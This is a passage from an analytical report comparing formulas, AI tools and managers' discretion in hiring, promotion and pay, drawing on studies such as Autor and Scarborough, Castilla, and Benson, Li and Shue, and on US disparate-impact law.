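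Experts do worse than formulas mainly because they are inconsistent. Suppose an assessor gives tests and interviews equal weight on average, but relies mostly on the interview for one candidate and mostly on the test for the next. Earlier research found that such changes usually make predictions worse, although they would improve predictions if the assessor had good reasons for them. A formula that copies an expert's average weights tends to predict better than the expert does. A small firm without enough data to calculate weights can therefore ask several experts to agree on a set of weights and then apply it to everyone.

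The formula's advantage was smaller for advancement than for job performance. This may be because the managers who decide who advances are impressed by the same things as the expert assessors. Formulas also have an advantage outside employment. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average than human judgement in studies of human health and behaviour.

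These results measure accuracy, not fairness between groups. One 1974 study in Kuncel and colleagues' analysis reported its results separately by race. The assessors' judgements correlated with job performance at 0.41 for the 91 white employees and 0.35 for the 35 black employees, while the formulas' predictions correlated at 0.63 and 0.78. Taken at face value, this means that using holistic judgement instead of a formula reduced accuracy more for black employees, but a formula with many inputs can fit 35 people very closely by chance. Label bias is also a problem wherever supervisors' ratings were the measure of job performance.

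### A personality test in 1,363 shops

Researchers need to compare a test with what managers did before to find out how it affects minority hiring. Autor and Scarborough made this comparison for a US retail chain in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2008). Until June 1999, the chain's shops hired people using a paper form and an interview. Over the next year, they installed terminals on which applicants took a 100-item personality test. Managers still interviewed applicants and made the decision, but they now saw each score as green (the top half), yellow (the next quarter) or red (the bottom quarter). The chain strongly discouraged them from hiring applicants with red scores, who made up less than 1% of hires.

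The shops adopted the test at different times, so Autor and Scarborough could compare those that had it with those that didn't yet. Their data covered 33,924 hires, of whom 8,363 had taken the test. Half of new staff left within 99 days. Workers hired with the test stayed 10% to 12% longer than those hired without it.

Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants 0.12 below. The shops hired about 9% of applicants. A strict cut-off that passed 9% of white applicants would have passed about 6.3% of black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. Yet the racial mix of hires did not measurably change, and workers in every group stayed longer.

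Autor and Scarborough argue that a test affects minority hiring only if it favours minority applicants more or less than managers already did. Suppose managers' interviews already rate group B 0.19 standard deviations below group A on average. A test with the same gap gives managers no new reason to prefer A, so it mostly helps them choose better within each group. The same test would help B if the interviews rated B 0.4 below A, and would hurt B if they rated the groups equally.

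The unchanged mix is good evidence that the test was no harder on minority applicants than the interviews had been. It doesn't show that either was fair, because two equally biased methods would also leave the mix unchanged. Autor and Scarborough simulated the hiring process and concluded that both were most plausibly unbiased. But they measured productivity by time in the job, and minority workers may leave sooner because a manager treats them badly. The score gaps on this test were also small, and an ability test with a gap of 0.8 could easily be harder on minority applicants than the managers it replaced.

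### Models that look for unfamiliar candidates

A trained model can be more accurate than recruiters and still select fewer minority applicants. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) used 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their CVs, and only a tenth of those they invited to interview were hired. Li and colleagues built two models to choose interviewees instead.

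The conventional model picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model also considers how uncertain each prediction is. Suppose one applicant resembles hundreds of earlier ones, and the model puts their chance at 20%, with a plausible range of 17% to 23%. Another has an unusual background and a predicted chance of 15%, with a range of 5% to 30%. The conventional model picks the first applicant, while the exploring model compares the tops of the ranges and picks the second. It then uses the interview result to improve its later predictions. This is a more targeted way to learn than promoting low scorers at random.

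| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. On these figures, recruiters selected them at about 0.7 times the rate of everyone else, and the conventional model at about 0.3 times. The exploring model selected them at about twice the rate of everyone else. A version that wasn't given applicants' race, ethnicity or sex still selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

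Li and colleagues applied the models only to old records, so they had to estimate how many of the models' choices the company would have hired, using similar applicants whom it had interviewed. This estimate would be too high if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data didn't record. Applicants had been randomly assigned to recruiters, so the researchers could check for this by comparing strict recruiters with lenient ones. The applicants whom strict recruiters chose did no better at interview, which suggests that recruiters spotted few weaknesses that the data missed.

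A more serious weakness is that "quality" here means the company made an offer and the applicant accepted. If the company's interviewers were biased, both models would have learned to select the applicants those interviewers preferred. The researchers also had performance ratings and promotion records for a small number of hires. These favoured the models over recruiters' choices, but they were noisy.

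The study still gives strong reason to doubt that formulas are fairer by default. Both models beat the recruiters on hiring rates, yet one more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees and the other more than doubled it. Another reason is that the pymetrics models showed adverse impact in about a tenth of the positions with enough data on Black applicants.

### AI scores and AI interviewers

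There is better evidence that discretion allows bias. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, advertised a real job for a web developer and had people from the technology industry assess the applicants. The assessors scored women substantially lower than men when they could see names, but equally when they couldn't. Showing them scores from a commercial AI tool along with the names also closed the gap.

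These results support the claim that scores can reduce bias between groups. But hiding the names also reduced bias, and an employer can do that without AI. Because the assessors kept their discretion, the experiment shows that a score can influence human judgement, not what happens when a formula replaces it. Assessors might also follow a biased score, though Avery and colleagues calculated that the tool would have to be substantially biased against women before using it led to less diversity than using no AI.

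In a related experiment, Avery and colleagues told some applicants that AI would assess them and others that a hiring team would. With AI, the gap between the shares of men and women who completed the application shrank by 36%, partly because more women finished and partly because fewer men did. Surveys suggested that women expected less bias from AI. When they combined both experiments, Avery and colleagues found that AI raised the representation of women at the 90th percentile of assessed applicants by 160%. Some of the gain in diversity came from men dropping out, which is not obviously fairer.

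*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer field experiment on AI assessment together with interviews that applicants record in their own time. The experiment found that human recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not, and the paper suggests that AI detects soft skills and potential that people overlook.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Only the interviewer varied; human recruiters evaluated every interview, along with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025).

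AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still in the job after 30 days, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that about 7% of the AI interviews had technical faults, and that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI interviews. Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI.

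People made all the decisions in this experiment, although it is sometimes read as a victory for algorithms over human judgement. The AI's advantage was in collecting information. FactoryFix, a recruitment technology vendor, says in *Do AI Interviews Actually Work?* that the AI covered 50% more key topics than human interviewers. That fits poorly with Kuncel and colleagues' view that people are good at gathering information and worse at combining it.

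The main results are about productivity. FactoryFix also says that applicants reported significantly less sex discrimination with the AI. That is encouraging, but a comparison of men's and women's offer rates would be better evidence, because applicants rarely know how an interviewer treated anyone else.

### Managers who overrule the score

Most employers that use scores let managers depart from them, in case a manager knows something the score leaves out. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, tested how well this works at 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Staff hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

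Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often managers overruled the colour ratings. They counted an exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the one with the worse colour and passed over the one with the better colour, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. That makes two exceptions, because the manager chose the yellow over two unhired greens. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have made six, so the exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average exception rate in the study was 22%.

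Managers with higher exception rates, meaning they overruled the test more often, made hires who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6% less time in the job. This suggests that managers did not overrule the test only when they knew better, because then those who did so more often should have hired better people. The test also helped less where managers often overruled it. It increased time in the job by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above that.

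The researchers also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens and yellows who had been passed over for a red stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red did. At the firms that recorded output per hour, hires made by managers who made more exceptions were no more productive, so the managers do not appear to have been accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers.

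Managers didn't make exceptions at random. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow because every green had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The result was similar when the researchers looked only at cases with enough greens to fill every vacancy, where this error is less likely. The result may not apply to skilled jobs, where managers can learn more from talking to a candidate, or to managers who will supervise the people they hire, which the recruiters in this study generally didn't do.

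Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers were often "biased or mistaken", but by bias they mean any preference that doesn't serve the firm, whether for fellow squash players or for white applicants. The study shows that limiting exceptions could keep staff longer. It didn't compare racial groups or men and women, so it doesn't show whether limiting exceptions would make hiring fairer.

Managers who rate people they already work with may also ignore a low score to protect the relationship. UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys in which 242 experienced managers evaluated a fictional employee. An algorithm rated the employee either high or low for customer relationships, and managers could use that rating or their own judgement. About 60% used the algorithm's rating when it was high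 and 42% when it was low. Reluctance to use the low rating was associated with worry about damaging the relationship with the employee, not with doubts about the algorithm's technical quality. A language model has no working relationship to protect, which may be why the model that Rilke and Sliwka tested gave the same ratings whether or not a bonus depended on them.

Letting managers adjust the final rating did not make them more willing to use a low one, but letting them change the weights on different parts of the customer feedback raised use of the low rating to 63%. Managers who could change the weights felt they understood how the algorithm worked.

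The experiment studied leniency and didn't compare groups, but leniency could easily become group bias. If managers are closer to employees of their own race or sex, they will be more reluctant to rate them low. The firm's records would then show that everyone had access to the same algorithm, even though managers had spared some employees its worst scores.

### Choosing the criteria before seeing the candidates

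Letting managers change the weights may get them to use an algorithm, but it also restores some of the discretion the algorithm was meant to remove. A manager who can see the result may try different weights until a favourite comes out ahead. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, studied how people make similar adjustments when they judge without a formula. In one of their experiments, participants assessed an applicant for police chief who was either streetwise or well educated and had either a man's or a woman's name. Participants tended to consider a quality more important for the job when a male applicant had it.

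This kind of bias is hard to catch because the decision-maker can honestly say that they chose the better-qualified candidate. Uhlmann and Cohen also found that the discrimination disappeared when participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

A later study casts doubt on how general the original bias is. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), including Uhlmann, repeated the work with a much larger sample and preregistered predictions, and did not reproduce the discrimination against women. The design also allowed for other explanations of how people choose between men and women, including that participants guess the study's purpose and answer accordingly.

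The replication makes the 2005 result a poor basis for claims about how employers treat women today. It is weaker evidence about whether committing to criteria beforehand works, because doing so can't remove discrimination that isn't there. There is still a good argument for fixing the weights beforehand, because it takes almost no effort and keeps an employer out of New Haven's position, which was considering new weights after seeing the exam results.

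Committing to a rule in advance does not make its criteria fair, since a firm can commit to a bad rule, such as marking down career breaks. A firm could get some of the benefit that Lin, Cheng and Humphreys found by letting managers help set the weights before any scores exist, then applying the same weights to everyone. Their experiment doesn't show whether managers would accept low ratings as readily under that arrangement.

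### Job tests and who becomes a manager

Even a well-designed score may backfire if managers resent it. In *Rage against the Iron Cage* (2015), Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev tracked how the share of managers from different groups changed at 816 US workplaces over about 30 years, after employers adopted various personnel rules. Measures that limited managers' discretion, including job tests and performance ratings, did not produce the gains their supporters expected. After employers introduced job tests, the shares of white women and several minority groups in management tended to fall. Measures that involved managers in finding and training people from these groups worked better.

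Dobbin and colleagues argue that managers resist rules that take decisions away from them. A manager might give the test only to some candidates, or ignore a friend's poor result. They also found that such rules worked better when someone, for example a diversity manager or a federal regulator, monitored the outcome.

This study directly concerns diversity, and it follows real workplaces for far longer than an experiment could. But employers chose when to adopt the rules, and one that introduced tests may have been changing in other ways too. The falls could also have come from the tests themselves rather than from resistance. If the tests had large score gaps between groups, minority candidates could have lost out even when managers followed the results exactly.

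The retail chain may have avoided these problems because its test had small score gaps and because every applicant took it at a terminal, so managers couldn't choose whom to test. It was also filling entry-level jobs, where managers may care less about having the final say than when choosing a fellow manager.

Performance ratings limit a manager's discretion less than tests do, because the manager usually writes the ratings. A promotion formula based on ratings applies the same weights to everyone, but it leaves the most important judgement, the rating itself, to the manager. Managers can also give unequal rewards to people with equal ratings, as Castilla found in studies of pay.

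## How equal scores lead to unequal promotions and pay

If a formula set raises from ratings alone, managers could not give different raises for the same rating. Where managers decide, bias can enter both when someone sets the rating and when someone decides how large a raise it earns. An employer needs to know which has happened, because training supervisors to rate fairly won't help women whose bosses give them smaller raises for the same rating.

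Suppose a firm rates 100 men and 100 women either high or low, then promotes some of them.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 40 | 30 |
| Rated high and promoted | 12 | 6 |
| Rated low | 60 | 70 |
| Rated low and promoted | 6 | 7 |
| All promoted | 18 | 13 |

The firm promotes 30% of the men with high ratings and 10% of those with low ones. At the same rates, it would promote 16 women, 9 with high ratings and 7 with low ones. Women get five fewer promotions than men, two because of their lower ratings and three because the firm promotes highly rated women at a lower rate than highly rated men.

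Neither number measures bias by itself. The men's higher ratings may come from better work, and the gap in promotions may come from something relevant that the promotion panel knew but that was not reflected in the ratings.

### Smaller raises for the same rating

Castilla (2008), in *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers*, looked for the second kind of bias at a large US service company given the pseudonym ServiCo. Supervisors there rated each employee from 1 to 5. A more senior manager, usually the unit head, then recommended who should get a raise and how much, and human resources approved the raises. ServiCo had separated rating from pay decisions so that supervisors could use the ratings to coach their staff.

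The data covered 8,898 support staff from 1996 to 2003. Ratings followed much the same pattern whatever the employee's sex, race or nationality, but raises did not. Among people with the same rating, job title, unit, supervisor and education level, salary growth was 0.4% lower for women than for men, 0.5% lower for black and Hispanic employees than for white ones, and 0.6% lower for foreign-born employees than for US-born ones. There was no clear gap for Asian American employees.

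These gaps look tiny, but Castilla's illustration probably understates them. In it, a man and a woman both start on $20,000, and his pay rises by 10% a year while hers rises by 9.96%. After ten years he earns about $51,900 and she earns $51,700. That calculation treats the 0.4% as a share of the raise. But the statistical model predicts salary, so the 0.4% is better read as a share of salary, which would reduce a 10% raise to about 9.6%. The woman would then earn about $50,000 after ten years, nearly $2,000 a year less than the man instead of $200 less.

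Getting a rating of 4 instead of 3 raised an employee's salary by about 1.0%, so the penalty for being a woman equaled about two fifths of a rating point. Most employees wouldn't have seen the penalty build up, because the average employee had been at the company for less than three years.

Women and minority employees were about as likely as white men to get a raise, though employees born abroad were less likely. For most groups, then, the difference was in the size of the raise, which colleagues couldn't see. Human resources staff told Castilla they did not change the amounts unit heads recommended. This suggests that the bias came from the unit heads, who were not accountable for those amounts.

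Differences in performance that the grades didn't capture could also explain the unequal pay. In 2003 about 72% of employees got one of the top two grades, so people with the same grade could differ a good deal in how well they worked. If white men tended to be the better workers within each grade, a unit head who noticed would have had a reason to pay them more. Castilla rejects this explanation because earlier experiments suggest that raters don't mark white men too harshly. That argument is reasonable, but the study can't test it because its only measure of performance is the ratings.

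The study shows very little about promotion, because only 262 promotions took place and no difference between groups was statistically significant. The best estimate is that women's promotion rate was about 20% lower than that of men with the same rating, but the data are consistent with anything from 40% lower to 7% higher.

### When a company says that it rewards merit

ServiCo repeatedly told its staff that performance determined their raises. Castilla and Benard tested whether such messages could make managers more biased. In three experiments, 445 people, mostly business students with work experience, played managers at an invented company. Each participant read a list of company values, ticked the ones they agreed with, and divided a $1,000 bonus pool among three employees. Two of the employees, a man and a woman, had the same rating and equally good written reviews. The third had a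 lower rating.

For some participants, the values stressed fairness and pay based on performance. For the others, they stressed something else.

| Experiment | Participants | Bonus gap when the values stressed merit | Bonus gap with other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 229 | Man $46 ahead | Woman $51 ahead |
| Second | 115 | Man $34 ahead | Woman $47 ahead |
| Third | 101 | Man $46 ahead | Woman $2 ahead |

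The two good employees got about $400 each on average, so $46 is more than a tenth of a typical bonus. In the first experiment, male and female participants responded to the merit values in much the same way. Participants might have favoured the good male employee only because he looked better next to a weaker man, so the weaker employee was a woman in the second experiment, but the result hardly changed.

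The women's lead in the right-hand column was a surprise, and it complicates the result. Under the other values in the first two experiments, raises were up to the manager. Castilla and Benard suspected that participants therefore worried the ratings were biased against women and gave the woman extra to compensate. When the researchers removed the wording about managers' discretion for the third experiment, the lead almost disappeared.

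But the difference between the two sets of values was then no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). In the first two experiments, more than half of the effect had come from the woman's lead under the other values. The experiments therefore give fairly good evidence that people who have just endorsed merit may still favour a man, but weaker evidence that talking about merit makes people more biased than saying nothing about it. The same two researchers ran all three experiments, with similar participants.

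The effect on promotion was weaker still. Participants in the first experiment rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they would recommend each employee for promotion. When the values stressed merit, the man averaged 5.18 and the woman 5.06. With the other values, he averaged 4.86 and she 5.02. This change was in the same direction as for bonuses, but it could easily be due to chance.

Castilla and Benard had predicted a weaker effect on promotions than on bonuses, because colleagues can see who gets promoted but usually can't see the size of anyone's bonus. The study's design may also have contributed, since giving the man a larger bonus left less money for someone else, whereas participants could recommend both employees equally strongly for promotion.

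They suggest two reasons why stressing merit might increase bias. People who have just endorsed fairness may feel they have proved they aren't prejudiced and so watch their own decisions less carefully. Or they may feel more objective and trust their first impressions more, including any stereotypes. The experiments tested neither explanation. The second draws on work by Uhlmann and Cohen, whose earlier experiment on hiring a police chief did not hold up when researchers repeated it with more people.

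### Making managers answer for raises

In 2004 Castilla showed ServiCo's chief executive and other senior managers how raises differed between groups. They decided to make managers more accountable for pay decisions and to make those decisions more transparent. *Accounting for the Gap* (Castilla, 2015) compared rewards for almost 9,000 employees before and after the change. Women, ethnic minorities and employees born abroad had received less than US-born white men with the same rating, job, unit and manager before the change, and the gap was smaller afterwards.

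This is encouraging because the company changed how it used the scores, which is where the earlier study had found the problem. But the later study didn't compare ServiCo with a similar company that lacked the new rules. The gap might have shrunk anyway if, for example, some of the most biased unit heads had left, or the company had less money for raises and so less room to treat people differently. ServiCo also introduced accountability and transparency together, so we can't tell whether either would have worked alone. And its managers knew that someone had found a gap and might look again, which may have mattered more than any particular rule.

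An employer that copies these measures should keep checking the ratings too. If a unit head has to justify any raise that doesn't match the rating, the easiest way to give a favourite an extra $1,000 is to get them a higher rating. People with equal ratings would then get equal raises, but the gap in pay would stay the same.

### Rating performance and potential

For promotions, many large companies use a nine-box grid. A manager rates each employee low, medium or high on performance and on potential, and the two ratings together put the employee in one of nine boxes.

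In *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, Benson, Li and Shue (2022) studied 29,809 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain that used this grid. Women made up 56% of its entry-level workers, 48% of department managers, 35% of store managers and 14% of district managers. The next table, from their *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025), gives the share of men and women in each box. The chain reserved the top-left box for new employees, whom the study left out.

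| | Low performance | Medium performance | High performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High potential | (new employees) | 3% of men, 2% of women | 2% of men, 2% of women |
| Medium potential | 3% of men, 3% of women | 23% of men, 19% of women | 10% of men, 9% of women |
| Low potential | 4% of men, 3% of women | 43% of men, 47% of women | 12% of men, 16% of women |

Women were more likely than men to get the top performance rating but less likely to get a medium or high potential rating. Managers put 16% of women and 12% of men in the bottom-right box, for people who do excellent work but aren't expected to advance.

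Among men with high performance ratings, 8% a year were promoted if their potential rating was low, 25% if it was medium and 35% if it was high. The figures for women were 6%, 25% and 33%. Men and women with the same ratings therefore had broadly similar chances of promotion, and much of the overall gap in promotion rates came from the ratings their managers had given them.

Overall, the chain promoted 12.6% of men and 11.0% of women each year, a gap of 1.6 percentage points. Benson and colleagues split this gap much as in the example at the start of this section. Women's lower potential ratings accounted for 0.9 points, while their higher performance ratings narrowed the gap by almost 0.2 points.

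### Whether the lower potential ratings were right

Benson and colleagues compared men and women who had the same performance and potential ratings in one year. The women received higher performance ratings a year later, both among all employees and among those who had just been promoted, yet their managers continued to rate their potential lower. This suggests that the lower potential ratings were not accurate forecasts of how much women would contribute.

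The women's lead was small, about 0.03 points on a three-point scale. But if managers had been right about women's potential, the women should have done no better than men with the same ratings.

A more serious difficulty is that the later results are ratings too. If managers overrated women's performance every year, women would seem to beat expectations even if they hadn't. Benson and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because employees never saw their ratings, so a manager couldn't use a high one to cheer someone up. Sales records also provide some evidence against it. Among 1,062 workers with both ratings and sales records, women had higher performance ratings than men and did better against their sales targets, yet they had lower potential ratings. Most management jobs have no such sales record, so the question remains open for them.

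Women were less likely than men to leave the chain, and they took only about 0.05 months more leave a year. Managers may still have expected women to quit or take time off, but they would have had to expect about four extra months of leave for it to explain the gap in potential ratings.

Men were more likely to quit when a colleague got a promotion and they didn't. Managers also rated each employee's risk of leaving, and those they considered more likely to leave tended to get higher potential ratings the following year. Some managers may therefore have used potential ratings to keep people who might leave, which rewards employees for being less committed. This can't be the main explanation for the gap in potential ratings, because adjusting for the risk of leaving reduces the gap by only 12% to 14%. Stereotypes about who looks like a leader may explain some of the rest. The gap was larger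 in counties where fewer women were managers, although such counties differ in many other ways.

Women may also have turned down promotions, which the data wouldn't show because they don't include offers. This probably matters most when the new job is far away. Women were 62% less likely than men to move to another state for a promotion, and potential ratings explained little of that gap. Promotions within the same state made up 90% of the total. Women were only 10% less likely to get one of these, and potential ratings explained about three quarters of the difference.

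Benson and colleagues also asked whether the chain held women to a higher standard. Among people who were promoted only because their kind of job had many openings that year, women later performed better than men. The difference in the 2025 appendix is only 0.05 points, about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, it suggests that the chain could have improved its management by promoting slightly more women and slightly fewer men.

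### A wholesaler with smaller gaps

The retail chain may not be typical. In *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions*, Kordsmeyer, Godehardt and colleagues (2026) studied 20,199 employees of a multinational wholesale company. Men got higher ratings for both performance and potential, but the differences were small to negligible. The differences varied with the mix of men and women in a department and, to some extent, with the manager's gender.

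Higher ratings were linked to promotion in much the same way for both sexes. This matches the retail chain, where men and women gained similar amounts from a better rating. Women could still have had a lower chance of promotion than men with the same rating. For example, if each extra grade adds five percentage points to everyone's chance but women start two points lower, they remain two points behind men at every grade.

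In both companies, then, a given rating appears to improve men's and women's chances of promotion about equally. The companies differ in how men and women are rated, especially in the size of the gap in potential ratings. One retail chain's potential ratings were probably biased, but other employers' may not be, and an employer can easily check its own.

A 2015 meta-analysis by Joshi and colleagues, cited by Kordsmeyer and colleagues, pooled 93 samples with 95,882 people and found a standardised difference (d) of only 0.04 between men's and women's performance. Suppose this difference favoured men and a firm promoted people purely on performance. If it promoted 12.6% of men, the retail chain's rate, it would promote about 11.8% of women. That gap is only half the size of the chain's, and women at the chain had higher performance ratings than men.

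Gaps in rewards can be much larger than gaps in performance. Castilla and Benard cite Elvira and Graham's study of a financial corporation where managers had discretion over bonus amounts. The study found a 25% difference between men's and women's performance bonuses in the same jobs. Since these figures come from different employers, they can't show how much of any one firm's reward gap is unfair. But an employer that finds a large gap in bonuses despite similar performance ratings should look for the cause in how managers set the bonuses.

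### What a firm loses by ignoring potential

The simplest remedy for biased potential ratings is to stop using them. Benson and colleagues estimated that promoting people without regard to potential ratings or sex would cut the retail chain's promotion gap by 65%, from 1.7 percentage points to 0.6, but would also lower the later performance of those promoted. The ratings did help predict performance. Among employees with the same current performance, those rated high in potential scored about 0.17 points higher the next year than those rated low.

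Promoting people only because they are good at their current job can put them in jobs they do badly, a problem known as the Peter Principle. The best salesperson in a shop may have no patience for training others, while an average one may be the person everybody asks for help. If the shop promotes its best salesperson, it ends up with a poor manager and no longer has that person selling.

An invented example shows how a firm might weigh the predictive value of potential ratings against their bias. Suppose past performance correlates at 0.30 with performance as a manager, potential ratings correlate at 0.25 with it, and the two correlate at only 0.1 with each other. The best combination of the two correlates at about 0.37 with performance as a manager. If the firm drops the potential ratings, the correlation falls to 0.30, and the firm loses about a fifth of its gain over choosing at random.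 But suppose managers also rate women's potential 0.2 standard deviations too low. If the firm uses both measures and promotes the top 10% of men, it will promote only about 8% of equally good women.

A firm could instead try to correct the bias. Benson and colleagues simulated raising the potential rating by one grade for women with the top performance rating, which eliminated the promotion gap and raised the expected performance of those promoted. But managers who knew about the adjustment could offset it by rating women lower. The adjustment also treats employees differently because of their sex, which raises the same kind of legal problem as adjusting scores by race. Replacing male managers is not an obvious solution either, because female managers at the chain gave men and women more similar potential ratings but rated everyone lower.

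Better information about potential would avoid these problems. Managers usually get little guidance on what potential means, so one may rate ambition while another rates the ability to run a busy shop. A firm could ask them to rate employees on specific parts of the higher job, such as planning a rota or dealing with a difficult employee. At the retail chain, the 16% of women rated high on performance but low on potential would also have been good candidates for trial promotions, such as standing in for managers on leave.

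## Explaining a score, contesting it and answering for it in law

Employees at the retail chain never saw their potential ratings, so a woman whose manager had rated her too low could not contest it. Procedural fairness concerns how an employer reaches a decision, whatever the outcome. It depends on whether people can learn the reasons for a score, correct errors in it, and reach someone able to change the result.

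Suppose a firm gives a test 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, and promotes anyone with a composite score of at least 78. A candidate who gets 80 on the test and 70 in the interview scores 76 and misses out. She can't check that score if it is all the firm tells her, but if she also sees the marks and weights, she may notice that her test mark should have been 85, which would raise her score to 79 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 70). She then needs to find someone who can correct the record and reverse the decision. If the firm used a trained model with hundreds of features, she couldn't redo the sum, but she could still check the facts fed into the model.

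### How workers judge algorithms and people

In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) asked 199 working adults to judge a company that was promoting or laying off half its staff. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the process 4.92 for fairness when managers made the choice and 4.21 when an algorithm did. They thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did but gave less attention to qualities such as leadership and attitude.

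Telling people more about the process did not remove the gap. In another experiment, students were told exactly what data a performance review would use, including a video in which employees put their results in context. They still rated the review less fair when an algorithm conducted it than when a manager did (3.87 compared with 4.35).

The gap was much smaller among people with something at stake. Newman and colleagues described a possible new process for promotions, layoffs and pay to 1,654 university employees, who rated it 3.52 with a human resources team in charge and 3.35 with an algorithm. The ratings depended more on what the process measured. Staff rated it 3.58 when it looked at things like leadership and potential, and 3.30 for things like hours worked and profitability. Only about 16% of the staff contacted took part, and the university never adopted the process.

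None of these descriptions suggested that the managers might be prejudiced, but a study in the University of New Hampshire's *AI vs. Human* (2025) did raise the possibility. Participants who expected a supervisor to be biased against them rated an AI evaluation at 4.66 out of 7 for trustworthiness and a human one at 2.71. Those who expected bias in their favour rated the human evaluation slightly higher, at 5.08 compared with 4.43 for the AI. People apparently want impartiality most when they expect bias to hurt them.

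That may explain why some groups trust algorithms more. Women looking for work are more willing to let an algorithm judge their prospects when the alternative is a man rather than a woman. *Knowing How Personnel Selection Algorithms Compare With Human Recruiters* reports three experiments with 1,382 people, who trusted a hiring algorithm more after learning that it led to the hiring of more women or minority applicants than human recruiters did. In Newman and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the preference for humans did not differ by sex or ethnicity. Group membership seems to affect people's trust in algorithms mainly by shaping what they expect from a human evaluator.

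Without such a prompt, most people still prefer a person. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to hiring algorithms*, had participants do paid tasks and then choose whether a human manager or an algorithm would decide between them and another worker. They chose the manager more often. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, gave 777 Americans one scenario each, about job applications, mortgages, medical insurance or prison sentences. Participants significantly preferred human decisions in three of the four scenarios.

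These preferences are a poor guide to which process treats people better. Biased managers slowed down employees in the French supermarkets, but the employees did not report that those managers disliked them. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *When fairness feels different* describes an experiment in which managers used algorithms that treated participants in measurably unfair ways. Women were consistently less likely than men to feel wronged. The researchers had not set out to study this difference, so the finding needs repeating. If it holds, an employer that waits for complaints will hear too little from women.

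### The Houston teachers

Houston's school district scored its teachers with a value-added formula, which estimates how much a teacher's pupils improved compared with similar pupils elsewhere. The software company SAS calculated the scores and treated its method as a trade secret. The district used the scores in decisions to dismiss teachers.

The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) a federal judge, Stephen Smith, considered what a teacher could do about a wrong score, which was almost nothing. The district did not check the calculations itself, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them with the limited access SAS allowed. Even a proven mistake was hard to fix. Each score depended on the others, so correcting one teacher's data meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change other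 teachers' scores.

Judge Smith rejected the claim that the formula was too inaccurate to use, because the Constitution requires only a rational link between such a measure and the district's goals. But he let the teachers take their procedural claim to trial, since a public employer can't take away a protected job without giving the employee a fair chance to challenge the reasons. The district settled the case later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not verify.

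The case is a useful warning about secrecy but a weak precedent for most workers, because it ended before trial and the constitutional right to due process binds governments, not private employers. A private warehouse in Texas can generally dismiss a packer over a score that nobody can check, as long as it doesn't break a contract or discriminate.

### What US law requires when selection rates differ

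Most challenges to private employers' scores therefore have to allege discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, while separate laws cover age and disability. A worker who alleges adverse impact, which US lawyers usually call "disparate impact", under Title VII first has to show that a particular practice, such as a test, causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the job, but the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

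A president can't repeal these rules, because Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991, but can stop federal agencies from enforcing them. Executive Order 14281, which Donald Trump signed in April 2025, told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close by the end of September 2025 any pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

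In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the agency's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. The opinion would require workers to rule out outside causes of the disparity from the start of a case and bring specific evidence of a better alternative. Its presumption that employers' requirements are job-related would also make it easy to defend hiring by years of experience, even though experience barely predicts performance.

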